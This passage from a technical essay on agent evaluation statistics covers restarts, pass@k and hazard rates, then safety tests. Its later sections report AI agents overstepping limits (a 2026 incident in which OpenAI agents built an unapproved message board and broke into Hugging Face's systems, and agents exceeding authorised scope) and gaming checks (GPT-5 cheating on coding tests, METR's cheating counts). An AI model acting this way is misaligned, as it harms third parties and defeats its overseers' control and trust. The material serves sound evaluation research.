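Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied individual steps directly in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of that group, Qwen3-32B without reasoning, was more likely than not to have made an error within 15 turns.

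The error rate per turn rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented histories that contained a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even after an error-free history, and it fell further as the share of errors increased. Models that reason before answering were not affected by earlier errors. Both of Zhao's models reason, so their rising hazard probably has a cause other than earlier errors.

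In real agent runs, one mistake often leads to more. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs on software, command-line and biology tasks. They counted a step as a mistake if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time and led away from any solution. After the first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. Software agents often missed their mistakes but recovered because tests and error messages exposed the problems. Agents operating a computer noticed their mistakes more often but stayed stuck.

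Ord was therefore largely right that agents recover badly, but a model in which any error is fatal overstates the problem. A step was also 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Part of this ratio may again reflect hidden difficulty, since an agent will make many mistakes in a row on a task it doesn't understand, even if none of them causes the next.

An agent's ability to recover from errors affects its hazard. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes runs in which an agent can make an error and then either recover from it or fail. Suppose a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing at each step. The hazard starts at zero, because no run contains an error yet, then rises and levels off. Half of the runs fail within about 44 steps if agents never recover, and within about 130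 if they have a 20% chance of recovering at each step. The hazard never falls during a run in this example, but it could still fall across a set of tasks with different recovery rates, because the runs that survive longest come mostly from tasks where recovery is easy.

### What evaluators should record

Evaluators need to know when runs go wrong, as well as how they end, to determine how the hazard changes during a task. The table, which largely follows Zhao, lists what each kind of record can show.

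| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| One outcome per task | The lowest possible value of k, under the prefix assumption |
| Several independent runs per task | How much hidden difficulty varies, and k itself under the prefix assumption |
| Whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint, in tasks of two lengths | Whether the early steps are harder in long tasks on average |
| The same, with each task run at both lengths | Whether they are harder for individual tasks |
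| Several checkpoints in each run | Whether the hazard rises or falls within tasks of that length, without the prefix assumption |

METR already repeats its runs, so checkpoints are the main thing missing. An evaluator could design a software project with ten stages, each with its own hidden tests, and give half of the runs instructions that end after stage five. The two versions should be identical except for the requested end point, including their starting files. The evaluator would compare how often the first five stages are correct in each version. The stages have to depend on each other in a fixed order, because an agent that can start with stage eight may pass few of the tests at the checkpoint even if its work is going well.

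Evaluators have to choose the checkpoint and the two lengths before they see any results. They should mix both versions in the same batches so that a slow server or a software update affects them equally. They should also publish the start time of each run and whether each human time was measured or estimated, since the evidence for a rising hazard in METR's 2026 suite depends on combining measured and estimated times.

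Some evaluators drop tasks that every model solves or that no model solves, because such tasks don't help to rank models. They should keep these tasks when estimating how the hazard changes during a task. In Zhao's simulations, dropping them raised the estimate of 1/k by 0.15 to 0.32, enough to make a rising hazard look constant.

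## When repeated attempts and restarts help

A run that is still going after an hour may be about to succeed, or it may be stuck on an early mistake. The user can keep waiting or restart the task from scratch. Random restarts removed the heavy tail from the run times of the solvers that Gomes and colleagues studied. They can help an AI agent when a run is slow because of bad luck, but not when it is slow because the task is hard.

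### The expected time with restarts

Suppose a user stops every run that has not succeeded by a limit L and starts a new, independent one. Let F(L) be the probability that a run succeeds by L, M(L) the restricted mean up to L, and R the expected total time until success. The first run takes M(L) on average. With probability 1 − F(L) it fails, and the user is back at the beginning with R still to go:

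R = M(L) + (1 − F(L)) × R

R = M(L) / F(L)

If running times are exponential, F(L) is 1 − exp(−λL) and M(L) is (1 − exp(−λL))/λ. The mean completion time with restarts, M(L)/F(L), is therefore 1/λ for every L, the same as without restarts. Restarting doesn't help because the remaining time of an unfinished run has the same distribution as the running time of a new one.

For other distributions, the mean excess e(L) decides the matter. The ordinary mean is M(L) + (1 − F(L)) × e(L), and comparing this with R shows that restarting at L lowers the mean exactly when e(L) is greater than the mean. In other words, restart when an old run has longer to go, on average, than a new one. Lorenz (2017), in *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts*, gives an equivalent criterion that also covers infinite means. Let Q(p) be the time by which a share p of runs has succeeded. Some restart limit lowers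 the mean E[T] if and only if some p below 1 satisfies

(1 − p) × Q(p)/E[T] + (1/E[T]) × ∫ Q(u) du < p, with the integral running from 0 to p.

The left side is M(L)/E[T] at L = Q(p), so this is the condition R < E[T] written in terms of p. As a quick test, restarts help if the median is less than half the mean. Stopping every run at the median takes two runs on average, and no run lasts longer than the median, so the expected total time is at most twice the median.

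A log-normal distribution passes the quick test when σ is above 1.18. Lorenz proves that every log-normal has a restart limit that lowers its mean, but the gain is marginal when σ is below about 0.8. Repeated runs by Bai and colleagues implied a σ of about one third for token use on a typical coding problem, so restarts there would save almost nothing.

Wörz and Lorenz extended the result to all long-tailed distributions that meet mild conditions. A distribution is long-tailed if a run that has lasted long enough is almost certain to last any given time longer. Formally, S(x + y)/S(x) tends to 1 as x grows, for every fixed y. The density f must be continuous, and either the mean must be infinite or the hazard h(t) and t² × f(t) must both approach limits as t grows. If the mean is finite, the hazard then falls towards zero, so the mean excess eventually exceeds the mean. According to Lorenz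 and Wörz, every named continuous long-tailed distribution they know of meets these conditions.

The theorem guarantees that a useful limit exists but doesn't give its value. Lorenz and Nickerl (2019), in *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT*, ran a solver 300 times on each of 1,632 logic problems. Using the best limit for each problem would have made the solver 1.39 times as fast on average. When they predicted the limits for new problems, the speedup fell to 1.06. Two fixed limits that the solver's developers had used did worse than limits fitted to each problem, because they were several orders of magnitude too short for some problems.

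### Restarting without knowing the distribution

Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman designed a sequence of limits in 1993 for users who know nothing about the distribution. In any unit of time, it begins

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

Each block repeats the previous block twice and then adds the next power of two. The first 15 runs spend 8 units of time on each length: eight runs of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8. By the time the sequence has spent long enough on a good length, it has spent about as much on each of the others, and the number of lengths grows only with the logarithm of the total time. The expected time is therefore at most a logarithmic factor longer than with the best fixed limit. Without knowing the distribution in advance, no strategy can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor.

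### Unlucky runs and slow tasks

Suppose that 80% of an agent's runs take 10 minutes, the other 20% take 1,000 minutes, and all of them succeed. The mean is 208 minutes. If run lengths are random and independent, and we restart any run that hasn't finished after 10 minutes, each attempt takes 10 minutes and succeeds 80% of the time, so the expected time falls to 10/0.8 = 12.5 minutes. Restarts can save this much time even without a heavy tail, since no run in this example lasts more than 1,000 minutes.

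Suppose instead that a fifth of the tasks always take 1,000 minutes and the rest always take 10. The pooled distribution of running times is the same, but restarting after 10 minutes never solves the slow tasks.

| Strategy | Mean time if slow runs are bad luck | Mean time if some tasks are always slow |
|---|---|---|
| Let every run finish | 208 minutes | 208 minutes |
| Restart every 10 minutes | 12.5 minutes | infinite, as a fifth of tasks are never solved |
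| Luby sequence, in minutes | 92 minutes | 2,307 minutes |

With the Luby sequence, the agent can't solve a slow task until the first run of 1,024 minutes, and it finishes after 11,240 minutes in total. The guarantee still holds because it is relative to the best strategy for that task, which takes 1,000 minutes.

An analyst with one run per task can't tell the two cases apart, and the restart formula applied to the pooled times gives 12.5 minutes in both. A few repeated runs can distinguish them. If run length depends on luck, two runs of the same task differ in length 32% of the time, so running ten tasks twice would reveal a difference with 98% probability. Runs of the same task never differ if the task alone determines their length. Because pooled times don't separate these cases, *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances* chooses a schedule for a set of problems from each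 problem's own distribution.

Real agents fall between these extremes. The intraclass correlation measures how similar the outcomes of repeated runs are: it is 0 if the task makes no difference and 1 if all runs of a task end the same way. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated it for 147,002 recorded runs by coding agents, covering four combinations of model and scaffold, and found values between 0.71 and 0.82. With a correlation of 0.8 and a success rate of 50%, two runs of the same task have different outcomes 10% of the time, compared with 50% if only luck mattered. Success for these agents therefore depends mostly on the task.

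### pass@k and pass^k

Two common measures describe repeated runs. For a task on which each run succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the probability that all of them succeed is

pass^k = p^k

The probability that at least one of several attempts succeeds is useful when somebody can recognise a correct answer among them. The probability that all the attempts succeed matters when every run has to work, as with an agent that handles refunds.

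To estimate them, an evaluator makes n runs of a task, where n is at least k, and counts the c successes. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The unbiased estimates are

pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

pass^k: C(c, k)/C(n, k)

The estimate of pass@k is the share of all possible groups of k recorded runs that contain at least one success, and the estimate of pass^k is the share that contain only successes. If two of four runs succeed, the estimates for k = 2 are 83% and 17%. Using the observed success rate, c/n, as the true success probability p gives 75% and 25% instead. On average, that shortcut makes pass@k too low and pass^k too high.

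The evaluator has to apply the formulas to each task separately and then average the results. If an agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half, pass@5 and pass^5 are both 50%. Applying the formulas to the overall success rate of 50% would give 97% and 3%.

The difference matters to anyone deciding how to divide a budget. In the earlier example of time limits, agent B scored 57% with a one-hour limit and 88% with a four-hour limit. A user with four hours per task could make one long run or up to four runs of one hour each. The long run succeeds 88% of the time. The result of the short runs depends on what lies behind the same score curve:

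| Why some runs of agent B take long or never finish | Success within four one-hour runs |
|---|---|
| Luck alone, separately in each run | 97% |
| A tenth of tasks are impossible, and luck decides the running time on the others | 88% |
| Each task always takes the same time | 57% |

### Why the average improves slowly

Brown and colleagues found in 2024 that pass@k, averaged over many problems, approaches 100% slowly as k grows. The negative logarithm of this average, which is close to the failure rate once failures are rare, fell as a power of k. This was puzzling because if each run solves a given problem with probability p, the chance that k independent runs all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially.

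Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalysed two sets of data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* In one, Pythia, a family of small open models, attempted 128 mathematics problems many times each. In the other, researchers repeatedly tried to make four chatbots comply with 159 harmful requests. The failure rate on each individual problem and request fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts, while the averages across problems and across requests mostly followed a power law.

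The power law comes from problems that the model can solve but almost never does. Suppose that the density of p across problems behaves like C × p^(b−1) near zero. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to exp(−kp), so the earlier calculation for a pool of tasks with different hazards applies, with attempts in place of time. For large k it gives

average failure rate ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse: under mild conditions, a power law in k requires a density of this form near zero.

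For example, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), or 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99. A problem with p = 0.5 would remain unsolved after nine attempts only 0.2% of the time, so the problems left after many attempts are nearly all very hard. Those still unsolved after 99 attempts have an average p of about 1%.

One chatbot, Llama 3 8B, didn't follow the power law. It had complied with every harmful request within the permitted number of attempts, so the data contained no requests with a tiny p, and the average rose faster. According to *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), the average failure rate falls faster than any power of k whenever values of p near zero are rare enough. Two other papers support the original explanation. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same law for any distribution of difficulty that behaves like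 a power near zero. In the simplified linear model of *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), only the hardest cases determine the exponent when the model's predictions are unbiased. Both derivations assume that the check for success makes no errors.

Predicting pass@k for a large k is difficult because a hundred runs can't distinguish a p of 0.001 from zero. Schaeffer and colleagues proposed fitting a distribution to the values of p and calculating pass@k from it. On synthetic data, this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the pass@k curve. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) then found that the fit gives too much weight to the hardest problems, even when p is spread evenly. Forecasts made this way would tend to understate what more attempts can achieve. If p is exactly zero on some problems, the curve levels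 off below 100%, and a power law fitted to the early attempts could instead overstate what more attempts can achieve.

### Wrong answers that pass the check

Repeated attempts help only if someone can tell when one has succeeded. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones, and the user restarts the agent until an answer passes. If each run is correct with probability 30%, then 0.30/(0.30 + 0.07), or 81%, of the accepted answers are correct. On a harder task where only 1% of runs are correct, the user would get an accepted answer after about nine attempts on average, but only 9% of accepted answers would be correct. So checks need to be most reliable on hard tasks, where high values of pass@k depend most on repeated attempts.

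The runs must also be independent for the formulas to hold. If each new run starts with broken files left by the last one, or if all runs depend on the same faulty server, a second failure is more likely than p implies.

### Restarting coding agents

Retrying after a run has failed uses only the resources needed for the new run, but interrupting an unfinished run may also throw away useful work. Srinivasan and colleagues measured the effect of interrupting runs by replaying recorded ones. Each agent had 75,000 tokens per task. After 20,000 tokens, a predictor scored the unfinished runs, and the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring half with other recorded runs of the same tasks. The replacements had to succeed within the remaining 55,000 tokens.

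| Scaffold and model | Solved without restarts | Solved with restarts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2% | 41.5% |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7% | 20.7% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2% | 20.2% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1% | 35.8% |

The comparison was repeated with other budgets and thresholds, and with randomly chosen restarts. Letting runs continue solved more tasks at a lower average cost in 216 of 224 settings. Seven of the other eight were exact ties, and in the eighth, restarting gained less than 0.01 percentage points.

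One reason is that a new run has to explore the code again with a smaller budget. The other is that the predictor couldn't identify which runs to stop. Given a successful and a failed run of the same task, it ranked the successful one higher about half the time, no better than chance, even though 88% of the runs in the largest data set had already executed a test when it ranked them. After 60,000 tokens it ranked them correctly 56% of the time, but only 23% of runs were still running.

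The same predictor scored somewhat higher, at 61%, when the comparison mixed different tasks, because it had partly learned which tasks are hard. A hypothetical predictor that uses only the success rate of other runs of the same task scores 97% on this mixed comparison, although it can't distinguish between runs of the same task. A high score on mixed tasks is therefore no evidence that a predictor can identify when to restart.

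In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a live test in which each new run got a full budget and, in one version, access to the stopped run's work. They used 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, with five runs each by Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model. A small monitoring model read the latest steps of each run and stopped the run if it predicted failure. They set the monitor to allow stopping about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. It stopped 194 of the 500 runs, including about 80 that would have succeeded. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages they report.

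| After an alarm | Successes lost | Failures rescued | Solved overall | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let the run continue | 0 | 0 | 66.6% | none |
| Restart from scratch | 22 | 23 | 66.8% | 18.2% |
| Restart with the old edits available | 7 | 33 | 71.8% | 43.8% |

Restarting from scratch turned failures into successes almost exactly as often as it turned successes into failures. The new runs solved 73% of the cases in which the stopped run would have succeeded, but only 20% of those in which it would have failed. If luck alone had determined which stopped runs would have succeeded, these rates would have been about equal, so even among the stopped runs, much of the difference in outcomes came from the tasks.

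In the version with saved edits, the agent in the new run could inspect the old code changes and apply or ignore them, but it couldn't see the reasoning behind them. To let the stopped agent complete its edits, the system kept it running until it had gone five steps without making one, which explains part of the extra token use. Cutting runs off at the alarm instead raised the share of would-be successes lost from 8.8% to 18.8%. With two other models, saved edits raised the share of problems solved by 3.8 and 3.0 percentage points, compared with 1.6 and 1.4 for restarts from scratch. Some of this advantage may come from the additional tokens used with saved edits.

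Stopping runs without replacing them saves money more reliably. With a stricter setting that aimed to lose about 5% of successes, Wang and colleagues saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens across four models. Srinivasan and colleagues object that a monitor that only recognises hard tasks uses 20,000 tokens to make a decision the user could have made before the run. Some developers also use restarts during training. In *LexiHorizon* (2026), a search agent whose run grows too long discards everything it has found and begins again. The discarded tokens still count towards the cost.

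## Safety conclusions drawn from short runs and average success rates

A safety test that stops too early can miss a dangerous ability that the agent would have shown with more time. It can also make a long deployment look safe when the harm would take longer to appear than the test lasted. Larger budgets help evaluators find these abilities, but even a long test is usually much shorter than the deployment it is meant to cover.

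### Hacking tests with larger budgets

The best evidence that evaluations with small budgets miss dangerous abilities comes from cybersecurity. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests by AISI and Irregular, another evaluator, on subsets of their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

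Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which is 4.6 doublings at a little over 5 points each. If a company's policy required extra safeguards above 20%, this model would reach that threshold at about 14 million tokens, but an evaluator who stopped at 2 million would report that it was far below.

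AISI's larger runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely, and the pattern may not hold outside cybersecurity. METR, for example, found only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens on its software tasks.

### The average run and the best run

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to break into over many steps. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder.

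| Range | Model | Reported in 2026 | Runs that solved the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 completed runs |
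| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. Three of the ten runs completed all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. Because the average doesn't show the three successes, someone who read only that figure would think the attack tends to stall two thirds of the way through. If runs are independent and a failed one doesn't alert the defenders, an attacker with a 30% success rate has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

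Bowley (2026), in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, drew a more reassuring conclusion from the same results. Bowley put the cost of a successful attack at $2,900 to $3,500, based on three or four runs per success, compared with $1,750 to $2,625 for a human expert who needs 14 hours. With AISI's estimate of 20 hours, the human would cost $2,500 to $3,800, about the same as the model. The average success rate is the right figure for this comparison because failed runs cost money, but it is less useful for deciding whether a model can take over a network at all. Costs have also fallen a lot since then.

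The Last Ones allowed 100 million tokens per run, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so its 3 out of 10 is a lower bound on what it could do with more tokens. A smaller budget could also have hidden differences between models. In a later test, AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, while Opus 4.6 went on to average about 16 steps. If the budget had run out at step 11, the two would have looked equally capable.

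Ten runs per model give only a rough success rate. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports 6 solutions in ten runs for the newer version, up from 3 for the older one. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer version's three solutions of Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, are better evidence of progress. Sample sizes can also change partway along a curve. For three older models, AISI had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 up to 100 million, so their average could jump at 10 million just because ten runs had dropped out.

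### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved a harder range in every completed run. The range had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes. The median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

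A shorter time limit could have reversed this result. With a five-hour limit, GPT-6.2 Astra would have scored 0 out of 12. With a 24-hour limit, it would have solved the range in at least half of its runs, while GPT-6 Astra would have failed in at least half. An evaluator using the 24-hour limit would have seen a large difference in ability between two models that both succeed in every run when given more time.

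Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. AISI left that run out of the success rate. This hardly matters here, since counting it as a failure would only lower the rate from 100% to 92%. The small number of runs matters more, because twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78% (the 95% lower bound, since 0.78¹² is about 5%).

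By the same arithmetic, twelve failures out of twelve would still be consistent with a true success rate of 22%. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Its failures support the claim that it is less capable than the Astra models more strongly than the claim that it can't break into such a network.

Other features of the test made the attack easier than it would be in practice. AISI disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The results therefore don't measure how likely an attack on a real company is to succeed. AISI still calls them "a floor, not a ceiling" for the models' abilities, since models that pass one test might also pass harder ones.

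### A thousand short runs without an incident

Suppose an evaluator makes 1,000 runs of 30 minutes each and sees no harmful incident. If the hazard of an incident is constant at λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in these 500 hours is exp(−500λ). The 95% upper bound is the value of λ that makes this chance 5%:

exp(−500λ) = 0.05

λ = log(20)/500 ≈ 0.006 per hour

At that hazard, the chance of at least one incident in a 100-hour deployment is 1 − exp(−0.6), or 45%. The true risk may be far lower, but 1,000 clean runs can't rule out a risk of 45%.

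The calculation also assumes that the hazard in the hundredth hour is the same as in the first half hour. If it follows a Weibull curve with shape k, the 100-hour risk that the test still allows is

1 − exp(−0.003 × 200^k)

where 200 is the ratio of 100 hours to half an hour. This gives 4% for a falling hazard with k = 0.5, and over 99.9% for a rising one with k = 1.5. If the evaluator doesn't know how the hazard changes, the test gives no bound at all for later hours, because no run lasted that long.

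The hazard might rise for practical reasons. An agent that works for long enough has to summarise its history, and the summary may leave out the agent's instructions. Bouke cites a study, *The Missing Boundary*, in which agents exceeded their authorised limits in 87% of runs when the summary omitted them. A half-hour test may end before the agent writes its first summary.

To lower the bound for a 100-hour deployment to 1%, the evaluator needs about 30,000 hours without an incident. These could come from 60,000 half-hour runs or 300 runs of 100 hours, but only the long runs give a bound that holds however the hazard changes over the 100 hours.

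Several other assumptions can make the bound too low:

- **Repeated tasks.** If the 1,000 runs consist of 20 tasks repeated 50 times, and the task alone determines whether an incident happens, the evaluator has only 20 independent observations. Up to 14% of tasks could then cause incidents.
- **Missed incidents.** If the evaluator detects only half of all incidents, the bound on the hazard doubles and the allowed 100-hour risk rises to 70%.
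- **Many agents.** If each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of causing an incident, the chance that at least one does is 63% when they are independent. Bouke points out that a shared model or environment can make them dependent, in which case the chance could be anywhere from 1% to 100%.

### Harm, success and the budget

An agent may also finish its task before the run has had time to cause harm. Bouke therefore treats harmful events as competing outcomes. At each attempt, a run may end in approved completion, a safe stop or a scope escape, which is an effect outside the limits the operator set. A monitor that can halt the agent adds a fourth ending. A run that exhausts its budget is censored. The share of runs that end in a scope escape is a cumulative incidence.

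Let s, g, e and d be the constant chances per attempt of completion, a safe stop, an escape and a halt by the monitor, and let h be their sum. A run is still going after j attempts with probability (1 − h)^j. Adding up the chances of an escape at each of the first K attempts gives

F(K) = e × (1 + (1 − h) + … + (1 − h)^(K−1)) = (e/h) × (1 − (1 − h)^K)

The table applies this formula to an unmonitored agent with a 1% chance of escape at each attempt. On a feasible task, the agent also has a 10% chance of finishing at each attempt. In the first two rows, it has a 4% chance of stopping safely.

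| Situation | Escape within 20 attempts | Within 100 attempts | With no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible task | 6% | 7% | 7% |
| Impossible task | 13% | 20% | 20% |
| Impossible task, agent never stops safely | 18% | 63% | 100% |

The escape hazard is the same in every row. The agent is safer on feasible tasks because it usually finishes before an escape happens. A test of only feasible tasks would therefore understate the risk on impossible ones, and a short budget would hide most of the effect of safe stopping.

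An incident at OpenAI fits this pattern. During a hacking evaluation in 2026, its agents set up an unapproved message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No model had solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The agents may also have spent longer on unsolved tasks, so this isn't a ratio of hazards. Participation rose with the models' reasoning effort, from about zero at the three lowest settings to about 7% at the highest, so a test at low effort would have found almost nothing.

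The formula also gives the largest budget that keeps the chance of an escape at or below a tolerance ε. It is the largest whole number K that satisfies

K ≤ log(1 − εh/e) / log(1 − h)

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of ending in an escape and a 5% chance of ending the run in any way, including escape, then accepting a 1% total risk of escape allows 13 attempts. Accepting a risk of 2% or more allows any number, because the total risk never exceeds 2%. Bouke warns that the limit holds only if the chances stay the same from one attempt to the next and don't change with the budget.

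The escape hazard depends on both the chance that the agent attempts something out of scope and the chance that the environment lets the attempt take effect. In one evaluation that Bouke cites, the agent attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs but carried it out in only 3. The resulting 12% rate of harm would be a poor estimate for the same agent in an environment with weaker controls, where the rate could approach 92%.

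### What evaluations leave out

Bouke's audit of 102 agent-safety evaluations found that most record harm but few record the outcomes that compete with it. Eighty-seven included an out-of-scope effect or a broken specification as a recorded outcome, only 26 treated a safe stop as a full outcome of its own, and 20 did both. Ninety didn't state whether the agent knew its budget, which makes it hard to apply their results to a different budget. None published everything needed to estimate all the hazards.

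Judging what an evaluation records is partly subjective. A second, blind coding of a sample agreed only moderately with the first, and 52 of the evaluations were coded only once. Even if every unclear answer were treated as a pass, none of the evaluations that published step-by-step records would meet all the requirements.

Leaving out safe stops can make an agent look worse than it is. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon a task, but the command failed because of a configuration error, and the model tried to give up seven more times. A record of final outcomes would contain no safe stop. In another test, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time on coding problems that could only be passed by cheating, but only 9% when it could refer the problem to a person instead.

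Cheating also complicates ordinary capability scores. In a June summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) reported that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. Suppose that out of 100 runs an agent solves 50 properly, cheats in 20 and fails 30. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 62.5% if the evaluator drops those runs. Evaluators who report cheating as a separate outcome don't have to choose among these rates, and they preserve the 20% figure, which may matter most for safety.

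### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

An evaluator who only counts incidents learns little from a test that produces none. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimate the probability that each query produces the unwanted behaviour, which they call the query's elicitation probability, p. Most queries have a tiny p, but a model that answers millions of queries will eventually receive some with a much larger p.

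The method transforms each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, shows that for many distributions the share of scores above a high threshold x falls roughly exponentially:

log P(ψ > x) ≈ b − a × x

The evaluator fits this line to the highest scores in the test. Among n queries, the largest score is typically near the point that a share 1/n of all scores exceed. Setting the left side to −log n and solving for p gives

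−log p_max ≈ C × n^(−1/a), where C = exp(−b/a)

The negative logarithm of the largest elicitation probability falls as a power of the number of queries. Suppose the largest probability is one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. The exponent of ten has gone from −6 to −4, so each further tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by two thirds. The forecast for the largest probability among a million queries is then about 6.5%.

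Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on behaviours including helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking power-seeking actions. They could predict when these behaviours would emerge across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

Small errors in the tail can still change a forecast a lot. If the riskiest of the 1,000 queries had a p of one in 32,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for a million queries would fall from 6.5% to 1.2%. The test queries also have to resemble the ones users will send, because the fitted line can't predict a behaviour that depends on a kind of request the test doesn't include. Testing more queries doesn't remove the need for longer runs. A forecast based on half-hour runs may be accurate for a million other half-hour runs but give no information about the hundredth hour of a single run.

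### Why evaluators prefer 50% and 80% to 99%

If failures have serious consequences, a 99% time horizon seems more relevant than a 50% one. METR doesn't report it, partly because measuring it would require many tasks. The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to time people doing them.

The time-horizon formula shows how many more runs are needed. With n runs at a task length where the agent succeeds with probability p, the standard error of the success rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). The logistic curve has a slope of β × p(1 − p) with respect to the logarithm of task length. Dividing the error by the slope gives the error in the logarithm of the horizon:

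error ≈ 1 / (β × √(n × p(1 − p)))

Estimating an 80% horizon takes about 1.6 times as many runs as estimating a 50% horizon to the same precision, and estimating a 99% horizon takes 25 times as many. These figures are optimistic because they assume that β is known and that the runs are independent.

Faulty tasks distort the 99% horizon far more than the 50% horizon. If 0.5% of tasks are impossible because of a broken scorer and β = 1, the measured 50% horizon is only 1% too short, but the measured 99% horizon is half its true length. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons do. That is reasonable evidence of how fast the 99% horizon is growing, but not of its length, which differs more than tenfold between plausible curves.

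A 50% horizon is easy to measure, but it isn't a cautious choice for safety. With β = 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours succeeds on 10% of 90-hour tasks, which may be enough for an attacker who can retry. The same agent is 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 6 minutes, which matters to a hospital that can't tolerate mistakes. To measure rare successes on long tasks, evaluators can test those tasks directly and report the best runs along with the average.

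An average is enough when each harm is small and reversible and the total harm is the sum of the individual harms. If an agent makes 10,000 runs a day and 0.1% of them cause a mistake that costs $50 to fix, the expected cost is $500 a day, and the operator can budget for it without knowing which runs will fail. Averages also work well for tracking progress between models, provided the tasks and budgets stay the same and no model's success rate is close to 0% or 100%. They work badly when a single incident could cause more damage than all the successful runs are worth, because there may be no later runs to offset the loss.

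## Economic forecasts from task lengths and success rates

An agent that can do 92% of an office's tasks may still leave more than half of the work to people. Suppose the times people take to do the tasks are log-normally distributed, with a median of one hour and a σ of 1.5, and the agent can do every task under eight hours and no others. Those tasks make up 92% of the total but only 45% of the hours, because the other 8% take people 20 hours each on average. A forecast based on the number of tasks would therefore overstate the share of work the agent can do by about a factor of two.

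### Share of tasks and share of hours

To get the share of hours, weight each task by its length. If f(t) is the probability density of human times and E[T] their mean, the density of hours is

g(t) = t × f(t) / E[T]

The share of all hours that lies in tasks shorter than x is the area under g up to x. For log-normal times, weighting by t moves the bell curve of log t to the right by σ² without changing its width, as in the earlier derivation of the mean. Therefore

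share of tasks under x = Φ((log x − μ)/σ)

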